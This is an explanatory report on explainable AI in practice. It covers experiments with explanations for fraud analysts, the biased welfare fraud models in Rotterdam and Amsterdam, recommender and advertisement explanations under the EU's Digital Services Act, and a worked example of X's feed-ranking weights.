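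Martin and colleagues' more useful contribution may be a by-product, their calculation of the fraud model's own regret on each batch of payments. It was 16.4% on the LIME batch, 13.3% on the score-only batch, 10.9% on the TreeSHAP batch and 10.2% on the TreeInterpreter batch, so the batches were unequal. LIME's poor result in the second experiment may therefore be due to harder or more expensive payments. Compared with the model on the same payments, the analysts improved most with LIME and next most with the score alone. The margins of error are wide here too, so this does not show that LIME works better, but it is a reason not to rank the three tools by the analysts' regret.

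Martin and colleagues then removed the record and kept only the score and the six listed features. Regret hardly changed for TreeInterpreter, at 7.2%, and rose modestly for TreeSHAP, to 9.7%. Analysts might therefore save time by reading six well-chosen features instead of the full record of about 112. In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts had suggested using explanations to rearrange the screen around the relevant information. But they also said that all the features of a legitimate payment matter about equally, which makes it risky to hide most of them.

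### Later studies that measure only opinions

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an industry estimate that false alarms take up about 27% of the working hours of teams that fight financial crime. Researchers keep proposing explanations to speed up alert review, but many don't measure the reviewers' decisions.

*Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (Na, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 24 professionals reviewed two suspicious cryptocurrency cases. For each case, they compared a list of features with a written account that matched the transactions to a known laundering pattern. They rated the written account as more trustworthy, useful and clear, which is good evidence of what investigators like to read. But both cases were real anomalies, so the study didn't test whether a persuasive account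 of an innocent customer would mislead them.

*Co-Investigator AI* (2025) also relies on ratings. Six investigators judged machine-drafted reports of suspicious activity to be about 70% complete and estimated that the drafts cut writing time by 61%. Gonzalez and Amo have announced a fraud detection experiment that will measure trust. They plan to vary the system's accuracy as well as its explanations, so they may at least learn whether trust rises with accuracy.

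Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, evaluated explanations without human participants by comparing them with the laundering patterns planted in synthetic data. The average overlap was 21.4%, against 1.0% for simpler baselines. This is a useful test of whether an explanation points to the right transactions, but it doesn't show whether investigators decide better as a result.

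### Later studies that measure decisions

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these, and its team overlaps with the earlier ones. The team collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from a real fraud system and from four public datasets on credit, income and maternal health. Each participant saw some cases without an explanation and others with one of eight versions of the Shapley value. The versions differ in what they substitute for a feature when they calculate its effect, such as a fixed value or values from other records. A lender makes the same choice when it picks a reference record.

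No version of the explanations made participants more accurate than having none, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues assigned the conditions at random, so the order of the stages can't explain this result, though it might explain those of the earlier experiments. They also found that popular automatic measures of explanations, such as how few features an explanation concentrates on, did not predict how clear or useful people found the explanations. However, much of the sample is not about fraud, and the main analysis pools all the datasets.

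They warn that explanations may encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Higher confidence is a reason to check for this bias, but doesn't prove it. Analysts at the retailer became more confident, but they did not escalate fewer payments or make significantly costlier decisions. A direct test would count how often people follow the model when it is wrong.

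In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) also found, in energy forecasting, that written explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. In their placebo test, adding text raised confidence regardless of its content. But their readers were language models, and the retailer's analysts did notice when an explanation was nonsense.

Sergio Jesus, who works at the fraud detection software vendor Feedzai, co-wrote all four studies (the two experiments at the retailer, the simulation and the 2026 study). Commercial interest is unlikely to have caused the negative results, since a vendor has little reason to publish evidence that explanations don't help. Still, four studies with a shared author and similar screens are weaker evidence than four independent ones.

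Results from systems in use look better but are harder to interpret. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month in which three analysts used a new system to find money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to 89%, while their number grew from 211 to 302 a month. The analysts also praised the written explanations. But at the same time, the company replaced its old rules with a new detection model, and a better model would raise the share of good alerts even if nobody read the explanations.

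The clearest positive result comes from a neighbouring field. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), people judged whether alerts about attacks on a computer network were real. When a tool directed them to the relevant features, their accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5% and their average time fell from 187 to 142 seconds. The percentages suggest that only 13 people took part, with four alerts each. Another version of the tool felt to participants like two displays, one with all the features and one with only the relevant ones, and their accuracy stayed at 65.4%. This difference is a reason to test the retailer's analysts' suggestion that explanations should reduce the clutter on their screens. The explanations they received had added six items to read.

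## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Several European governments have scored welfare claimants for signs of fraud. In Rotterdam and Amsterdam, claimants' advocates and journalists wanted to understand these models because they suspected discrimination, for which there was a recent precedent. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, after an algorithm had built risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or migrants' children, and the scandal brought down the national government in 2021.

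### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, it used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank them by risk, and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

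The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 information requests to authorities in a dozen countries. Out of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code, according to the newsroom's overview, *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Rotterdam also sent a list of the model's features, its own performance evaluations and, when it faced possible court action, the model itself.

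Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each feature instead. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the file behind the charts contained the real records, without names. The city later confirmed that it had disclosed the records by accident.

The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 features. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article from the same investigation that also ran in WIRED, counts 54 features that recorded caseworkers' subjective judgments. Some faults could be found without running the model. For one field, the model received a 1 if a caseworker had written any comment and a 0 if the field was blank, so a note that a claimant "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as praise. Half the people in the data had a 0 for their native language,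 and the city did not know what that code meant.

### Testing with constructed claimants

Braun and colleagues first counted how many people in each group scored in the top 10%, which Rotterdam treated as high risk. Parents appeared there almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the records would predict. That alone does not show that the model penalized parenthood, because parents may also differ from other claimants in age, past relationships and much else.

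To isolate a feature's effect, the team copied all the records, changed only that feature and scored the copies. Bank developers do the same calculation when they draw partial dependence plots. When the team set every record to one child, about 10.9% passed the high-risk cut-off instead of 10%. Most of the gap between parents and other claimants therefore came from features that tend to accompany parenthood.

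Women's real scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team changed only the sex, by contrast, the gap grew to almost 0.02, so other differences between men and women had partly hidden the penalty for being a woman. A record was 1.25 times as likely to count as high risk if it described a woman.

Age mattered more. It could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, and the youngest people scored highest. About 20 features concerned language. When the team set everyone's Dutch to poor, the records were 2.2 times as likely to count as high risk as when it was set to strong. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination on the basis of origin.

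The team also had to avoid creating impossible records. It found more than 130 rules linking one feature to another. For example, when it made someone a parent, it also gave them at least one child. Some odd combinations may have remained, such as a person over 60 with a young child.

The reporters then made up individual claimants. They started with a typical 30-year-old man, who was at position 16,815 on a list where people above about 27,000 risked investigation. Changing his sex to female added 4,542 places. Two children added 2,134, the end of a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959. The result was "Sara", a struggling single mother at about position 28,700. A migrant they called "Yusef" reached a similar position because of his language, his neighbourhood, his shared flat, and a caseworker's doubts that he would find a job.

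These examples make the model's behaviour easy to understand. Unlike a Shapley value, however, the size of each step depends on the order of the changes. The positions are also estimates, because Braun and colleagues simulated the list of 30,000 scores from the average and spread that Rotterdam gave them.

### How well Rotterdam's model predicted

Rotterdam's evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. When the city investigated people at random, it found a breach of the rules in about 21% of cases. If the 50% refers to the share of investigations that find a breach, the model would have raised that share to about 32%, and two thirds of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's accuracy graph for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is slightly too harsh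 if the 50% figure is right, but the result is still poor for such an intrusive system.

The training data for Rotterdam's model covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, some after anonymous tips and some in checks on particular groups, such as all the men in one postcode. Only 52 were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample, yet age was the model's most important feature. Honest mistakes on a form were also in the same category as deliberate fraud.

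The journalists could not find out whether the model was wrong about women or parents more often than about other people, because Rotterdam withheld the results of individual investigations. If young claimants broke the rules more often, even an accurate model would give them higher scores. The results would not have fully answered the question either, because a city finds more breaches in the groups it investigates most.

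Rotterdam accepted the journalists' main findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of features four times before it suspended the model in 2021, well before the journalists published. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that the city could have identified the biases before launch by examining the model's categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. That is plausible for the language features, but examining the categories could not have shown how often the model would be wrong.

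### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam began work on its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid such mistakes. The model scored new applications for welfare, not current recipients, and was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which applications go to investigators. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share finding real errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

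Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model's design. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, with only 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out sex, nationality and age, and obvious stand-ins such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

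The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, objected and persuaded the city to use fewer features and drop age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop the project, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

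### Four ways to measure the bias

Amsterdam had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and then tested it on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Investigators checked which flagged applications really deserved a closer look. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
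| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in every row except the third, which shows that its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The measures disagree because investigators considered about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch applications worth investigating (calculated from the table). When these rates differ, no realistic model can make all four rows equal for both groups.

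The city chose to equalize the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. This choice is defensible, since such investigations can be frightening and delay payments, but it is political rather than technical. Applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst on the measure the city chose. The model wrongly flagged them at nearly twice the rate of applicants with a Western nationality.

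### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to cases where a Western national's application had merited investigation or a non-Western national's had not, and less weight to the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, so features that were proxies for nationality became less useful for prediction.

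On the earlier applications, the method worked. The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in a live pilot in 2023, and the bias came back in the opposite direction:

| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | About equal | Men, about as before |
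| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Some of the reversal may be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, the gap would also be about 22%, and a difference that size could easily arise by chance. But the city needed evidence that the model was fair, and the pilot didn't provide any.

The model also failed at its main task. In internal tests it had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but in the pilot it sent more applications to investigators and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging an application was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations but would not necessarily have removed the bias.

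Project staff wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found biased. This is a fair criticism of what the city did next, since it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. It is a weaker argument for keeping the model, which was also biased and did not improve accuracy.

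### What people learned by reading the models

Amsterdam's critics could influence the design before launch because they knew which features the city was considering. A short list of those features in plain language was more useful for this than an additive formula. Rotterdam's feature list was also revealing, although its model was far too complex to read. An additive formula helps more with individual cases, because an applicant or caseworker can see how much each feature added to a score and check whether the underlying fact is correct.

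Nobody could have discovered Amsterdam's bias against women by reading the formula. The model did not use sex as a feature, so the test from Rotterdam, in which reporters changed only a claimant's sex, would have found no effect. The bias came from how the 15 features and the model's errors were distributed among real applicants. The model's curves would also have looked the same before and during the pilot, even though the group that suffered more from errors changed.

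Outcome data also have limits, because people find only the disparities they test for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave other groups worse off, such as migrant women. The journalists found a similar problem with parents, which the city had never checked for. The model had been more likely to flag parents wrongly from the start, and reweighting widened the gap.

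Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving the journalists individual results, so the journalists wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, Rotterdam could have answered the main open question about its model in the same way.

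### The case for secrecy and the SyRI judgment

Authorities usually justify keeping fraud models secret by saying that disclosure would help people cheat and would expose a supplier's technology. Warning claimants of an investigation can also undermine it, because someone who expects a home visit can hide signs of an undeclared partner. The AI Act's exception for fraud detection probably reflects the concern about cheating.

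The Dutch state used the argument about cheating to defend SyRI, a system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. SyRI could link 17 categories of government data about a person, including debts, education and benefits. It gave points for each warning sign, and more for rarer ones. If the total passed a cut-off, government analysts reviewed the case and could file a risk report. The report stayed on a register for up to two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person about it.

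The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate and sufficiently pressing aim, and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. But the state had refused to disclose the warning signs and the model, even to the court, because people could then adjust their behaviour. The judges therefore couldn't check the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree.

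The court gave two main reasons why this secrecy mattered. First, people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how it was produced. Second, officials had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, so it risked linking fraud with poverty or a migrant background. Outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards prevented this. A human check of each case did not solve the problem, because the method for that check was also secret.

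The judgment does not require governments to publish every fraud model. The court objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight", so a confidential model might be acceptable if an independent body examines it. The court also criticized the amount of data involved and the lack of an independent review before each project, so it might still have ruled against SyRI if the government had only been more open.

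The risk of evasion depends on the feature. One published example of a SyRI warning sign was a person who rents several lock-up garages and registers many vehicles in a short time. A fraudster who knew this could register the vehicles in other people's names. But claimants cannot make themselves older to lower their risk scores, and a claimant who passed a Dutch test to lower hers would be meeting an existing legal requirement. Some of Rotterdam's other features were easier to manipulate, such as the number of emails a claimant had sent to the city.

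Authorities can also limit evasion without hiding everything. They can publish the features but not the exact threshold, and investigate some people at random, as Rotterdam did alongside its model. They can also wait until an investigation is over before telling people that a model selected them. This avoids warning suspects and would let people challenge errors with little harm to later investigations. When government-backed auditors examined Rotterdam's system in 2021, they found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them, according to another article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

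The supplier's interest is the weakest reason for secrecy. A public authority can demand access when it buys a model, and a court can examine trade secrets in private, as the CJEU required in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

### Welfare scoring since the two projects

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in March 2025 that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants. Rotterdam told Braun and colleagues that it was developing a replacement that would be transparent and easy to explain, but declined to share details.

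The Netherlands phased out a national fraud scorecard in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that several other municipalities continued to use separate software with the same scoring formula. In October 2026, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* reported that the government's framework for responsible algorithms was often unknown or too complex, that entries in the public Algorithm Register were incomplete, and that purchased algorithms were being overlooked. The register is of little help to outsiders if it omits the models that most need checking.

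Amnesty International wants government risk profiling banned and has called on authorities to stop using it immediately (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). Better procedures may not gain the trust of the people affected. In a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions.

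France's national family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias. By June 2025, campaigners were taking the agency to court, alleging that the model discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities.

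## Telling users why an item or advertisement was shown

People can ignore a recommended film, unlike a welfare investigation, so a company that explains its recommendations may want to do more than inform them. Tintarev and Masthoff distinguish seven aims for explanations in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*. The last column of the table gives one possible way to test for each.

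| Aim | What the explanation should do | A sign that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | Users can say correctly why an item appeared |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | Users correct a mistake and the recommendations change |
| Trust | Increase confidence in the system | Users rely on it more |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | Users like what they chose as much as they expected to |
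| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | More users try or buy |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | Decisions take less time |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | Users rate it higher |

An explanation can achieve one aim and fail at another. "Customers who bought this item also bought" gives a shopper some idea of how the system works, but little help in judging the item. Telling her that a film "is a funny comedy" may help her decide whether to watch it, but that explanation isn't transparent if the system chose the film only because people with similar tastes liked it. Tintarev and Masthoff add that transparency can reduce trust if users see how the system works and think it works badly. The most important commercial conflict is between persuasiveness and effectiveness, because a shop can profit from selling people things they end up disliking.

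### Films and books

The early experiments used collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's rating of an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes, called neighbours. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) showed 78 users of the film site MovieLens 21 displays, each explaining why the site recommended a film. They hid the film titles and asked users how likely they were to go and see each film, on a scale from 1 to 7.

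A simple bar chart of the neighbours' ratings, with the good ratings grouped together, scored highest, at 5.25. A statement that MovieLens had predicted the user's ratings correctly 80% of the time scored 5.19. Two displays with no supporting data scored about 4.5. Some of the more detailed displays scored lower, including a complex graph of the neighbours' ratings and their similarity to the user.

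The runner-up explanation contained no information about the film, so it could hardly have helped anyone judge whether to watch it. The experiment measured how persuasive the explanations were. In a second experiment on the live site, 86% of the users who answered a survey wanted MovieLens to add the explanations, but Herlocker and colleagues could not show that the explanations helped people choose films better.

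Bilgic and Mooney (2005) tested effectiveness directly in *Explaining Recommendations*. Their 34 participants, mostly students, rated books they knew, and a system recommended others. They first saw only the explanation for a recommended book, without its title or author, and rated the book from 1 to 5. They then read its Amazon page, including the reviews, and rated it again. If the explanation had given them an accurate impression, the two ratings should have been close.

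One type of explanation listed keywords that linked the book to the participant's tastes. Another listed the participant's own earlier ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. Neither made people overrate books on average. The third type, the neighbour chart that had won the MovieLens test, raised first ratings about 0.74 points above second ratings, which averaged 3.75. A likely reason is that the system recommends books because the neighbours liked them, so the chart looks favourable for nearly every recommended book.

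The sample was small, and reading reviews is a weak substitute for reading a book. An average difference of zero can also hide large errors, as when one reader overrates a book by two points and another underrates it by two. Still, a site that chose its display by counting purchases would have picked the one that misled readers most consistently.

Tintarev and Masthoff used the same before-and-after comparison in experiments with films and cameras. Contrary to their expectations, explanations were less effective when they mentioned the features that a particular user cared about, although this may have increased satisfaction. In one of the film experiments, people watched the films, so the result doesn't depend only on reviews.

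They also warn that many studies of effectiveness measure something else. Some researchers ask users whether an explanation helps them judge a film, which measures how helpful the explanation seems. The fraud analysts' high ratings of LIME are a reason not to treat perceived helpfulness as effectiveness.

### Facebook's advertisement explanations

Facebook users can click "Why am I seeing this?" on an advertisement. In *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) tested whether the answers were true. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanations for them. The researchers then bought advertisements aimed at these volunteers and compared the targeting they had chosen with the reasons Facebook gave.

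This test is stronger than most in credit scoring because the team knew exactly which attributes it had selected, whereas credit researchers seldom know the true reasons for a refusal. The team could check only the advertiser's part of the decision, however, because it did not know how Facebook chose its advertisements over others competing for the same space.

The explanations were often incomplete. If an advertiser combined several attributes, Facebook named at most one of them, along with basic details such as age and location. Among similar attributes, it appeared to name the most common one. If a lender targeted people interested in both music and bankruptcy advice, the explanation would mention only music, and the user would learn almost nothing from it. An advertiser could exploit this by adding a very common interest to hide a sensitive one.

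Some explanations were also misleading, because they suggested targeting criteria that the researchers had never chosen. Facebook's separate ad preferences page, meant to show users what the company had inferred about them, was vague and left out information from data brokers.

A US lender must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, whereas Facebook's method of explaining ads favoured the least informative attribute. The company may have had an innocent motive, such as keeping explanations short or not startling people, but the choice also suited advertisers who would prefer not to reveal their targeting. Bordt and colleagues describe this conflict of interest.

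Since then, Meta, Facebook's owner, has moved towards targeting by AI. Advertisers can give few criteria or none and let Meta's models find the audience. Even a complete list of the advertiser's criteria is then less useful as an explanation, because the models largely determine who sees the advertisement. When researchers collected explanations under the newer system, most explanations for local advertisements mentioned no location criterion.

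### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a product description and a user's history into a fluent, personal explanation. In *On explaining recommendations with Large Language Models*, Said (2025) searched publications from the two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found 232 articles, only six of which directly addressed this use. The search is two years old, so there is certainly more work today. Early studies relied heavily on users' opinions.

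One of these is *Leveraging ChatGPT for Automated Human-centered Explanations in Recommender Systems*, in which Silva, Marinho and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT recommend films and explain its choices. Participants tended to prefer its recommendations to randomly chosen popular films, and when they didn't know a film, they found personalized explanations more effective than generic ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tintarev and Masthoff's result, because Silva and colleagues asked people how effective the explanations seemed and did not compare what they expected of a film with what they thought after watching it.

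Faithfulness is a bigger problem if a separate ranker chooses the items and the language model only writes the text. Suppose a streaming company promotes its own thriller because it pays no licence fee for it, and the language model writes that the user will enjoy the film's slow pace. That may be true and may even help her decide, but it isn't why the film was recommended to her. If the language model receives only the film's description and the user's history, its input doesn't include the real reason. Better writing could make the explanation more persuasive without making it more faithful.

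### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms that use recommender systems to describe the main parameters of these systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The description must cover the most significant criteria and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". Platforms must also describe any options users have to change or influence the parameters.

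This is a global explanation, so a platform can comply by writing that it favours posts the user is likely to comment on, without explaining why a particular post appeared. The article also does not clearly require the platform to publish the weights in its formula. For advertisements, Article 26 more specifically requires platforms to let users find out, directly from each advertisement, the main parameters that determined who would see it and, where applicable, how to change them.

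If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, Article 27(3) requires it to let users choose among them at any time, through a control that is easy to reach from the part of the site where the ordering happens. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Platforms often comply by offering a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts.

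Even the basic disclosures can fail. Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, notes that Facebook's page on the main parameters of its notification recommendations appeared blank before an update in March 2025. The European Commission has also opened proceedings against the online shop Shein that cover the transparency of its recommender systems, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #8*. (The DSA's audits and data access rules give outsiders other ways to check a platform.)

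### The disputes over Meta's feeds

The first court case on these rules was more about users' control over their feeds than about explanations. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because the feed without profiling was hard to find on Facebook and Instagram. Its other complaint, as Fabbri summarizes it, was that Meta switched users who had chosen a chronological feed back to the profiled one when they closed the app or moved to another section. On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach and to preserve Dutch users' choices.

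In April 2025, Bits of Freedom had also joined EDRi and two other organizations in filing a complaint with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, on behalf of an Irish user. Ireland supervises many large platforms because their European headquarters are there. The regulator acted 13 months later, and EDRi complained in *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026) that Meta's conduct had gone on too long by then.

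On 5 May 2026, Coimisiún na Meán opened two investigations, one into Facebook and one into Instagram. It will examine whether users can select and change their feed directly and easily, as Article 27(3) requires, and whether the design manipulates or deceives them into keeping the profiled feed, which Article 25 prohibits (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). The maximum fine is 6% of turnover.

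Meta denies breaking the law and told the Irish Examiner (*Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over 'dark patterns'*) that it had announced an option without profiling in 2023. That answers only part of the complaint, since users may still struggle to find the option or keep it switched on.

In July 2026, Meta got permission to challenge the investigations in the Irish High Court. EchoLive.ie's *Facebook parent firm Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* reports that Meta argues, in part, that the regulator should not have investigated the American parent company because its Irish subsidiary is the only provider of Facebook and Instagram in the EU.

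Elon Musk and X Holdings, a parent company of the social network X, had made a similar argument against an investigation into X's handling of user appeals. The High Court rejected their challenge in November 2026, though Irish Legal News' *High Court* reports that they can raise the same issues again if the investigation goes against them. The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk's 'lead' challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026) reports that the judge intended the decision as a form of lead judgment that would allow shorter judgments in the other cases. The ruling makes it harder for Meta to stop the investigations early. By early December 2026, the regulator had not announced a finding in either of them.

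### Whether controls work better than explanations

A user who is tired of diet videos may not care why she sees them, as long as she can make them stop. A control that does this is also easier for regulators to test than an explanation, because they can use it and count what appears afterwards, whereas checking an explanation requires knowing what the ranker computed.

Such tests have found that some popular controls do little. In *Does This Button Work?*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) studied YouTube with the help of 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension added a button for rejecting a video. Depending on the volunteer's group, a click sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, none. The researchers then compared how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones:

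| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

A machine learning model judged which videos were similar, so the percentages depend partly on that model. YouTube objected that it doesn't intend these controls to remove whole topics, because doing so could trap viewers in an echo chamber. That is a reasonable design choice, but a person who clicks "Not interested" probably expects more than an 11% reduction.

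Researchers studying AI targeting randomly assigned participants to select Meta's "See less" control for one of two advertising topics, weight control or parenting. Selecting it did not significantly reduce the number of advertisements on those topics, and the explanations did not include the reason the advertisements kept coming.

Controls and explanations may work best together. *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders* (Knijnenburg, Bostandjiev and colleagues, 2012) tested both with 267 people who used a system that recommended music based on their Facebook friends' tastes. Some participants could adjust how much weight each friend or item received, and some saw a graph of how the recommendations came about. Both features made participants feel they understood and controlled the system better, and increased their satisfaction. These findings are again based on participants' opinions,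 but the controls in this study did change the recommendations.

A working control can still give people a feed that is worse in some respects. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes did not change significantly. The results may not apply to people who choose a chronological feed themselves, and Meta's emergency measures against misinformation at the time may have made its default feed look better than it normally would.

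The DSA therefore gives users only crude control by requiring at least one option without profiling. Someone who likes personalized videos but wants fewer about dieting has to choose between two feeds, neither of which suits her. Fabbri built an experimental short-video platform with finer controls. Users can set their preferred topics and the diversity of their recommendations with sliders, and decide how many videos each of two algorithms supplies. To choose sensibly between the algorithms, they need to know how they differ, which a sentence or two may be enough to explain.

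## Auditing the ranking of posts on X

Controls and explanations help one user at a time, but a regulator can't use them to find out whether a ranker promotes hostile posts to millions of people. Outsiders can investigate that by reading the ranker's code or by measuring what appears in people's feeds. X, called Twitter until July 2023, is a good place to compare the two approaches because the company has published ranking code several times and independent researchers have tested its feed.

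### The 2023 ranker

Twitter first released the code on 31 March 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how it produced the default feed, called For You. For each request, the system collected about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple model narrowed the pool. A neural network called the Heavy Ranker then read several thousand features of the user, the author and the post, and predicted how likely the user was to take each of ten actions, such as liking or reporting the post. Like other feed rankers, the system combined these predictions in a weighted sum:

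$$S=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Here *S* is the post's score, *p* is the predicted probability of action *k*, and *w* is that action's weight. The system also applied filters, for example to remove posts from blocked accounts.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that Twitter stored the weights separately from the code because it changed them often. Twitter soon replaced the first published set, which it said was left over from earlier management. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* (Landian News) lists the new weights.

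Suppose the system has to rank a friend's hiking photo and a provocative post about taxes for the same viewer. The table uses six of the ten weights and assumes the other four terms are equal for both posts. The probabilities are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Hiking photo | Tax post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% → 0.100 | 4% → 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1 | 4% → 0.040 | 1% → 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% → 0.135 | 6% → 0.810 |
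| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.2% → 0.150 | 1% → 0.750 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% → −0.074 | 0.5% → −0.370 |
| Report | −369 | 0% → 0 | 0.05% → −0.185 |
| **Score** | | **0.351** | **1.035** |

The tax post ranks first, although the viewer is five times as likely to like the photo. Almost all of the tax post's positive score comes from her chance of replying. If the model predicted a 1.5% chance of negative feedback on the tax post instead of 0.5%, the post's score would fall to 0.295 and the photo would rank first.

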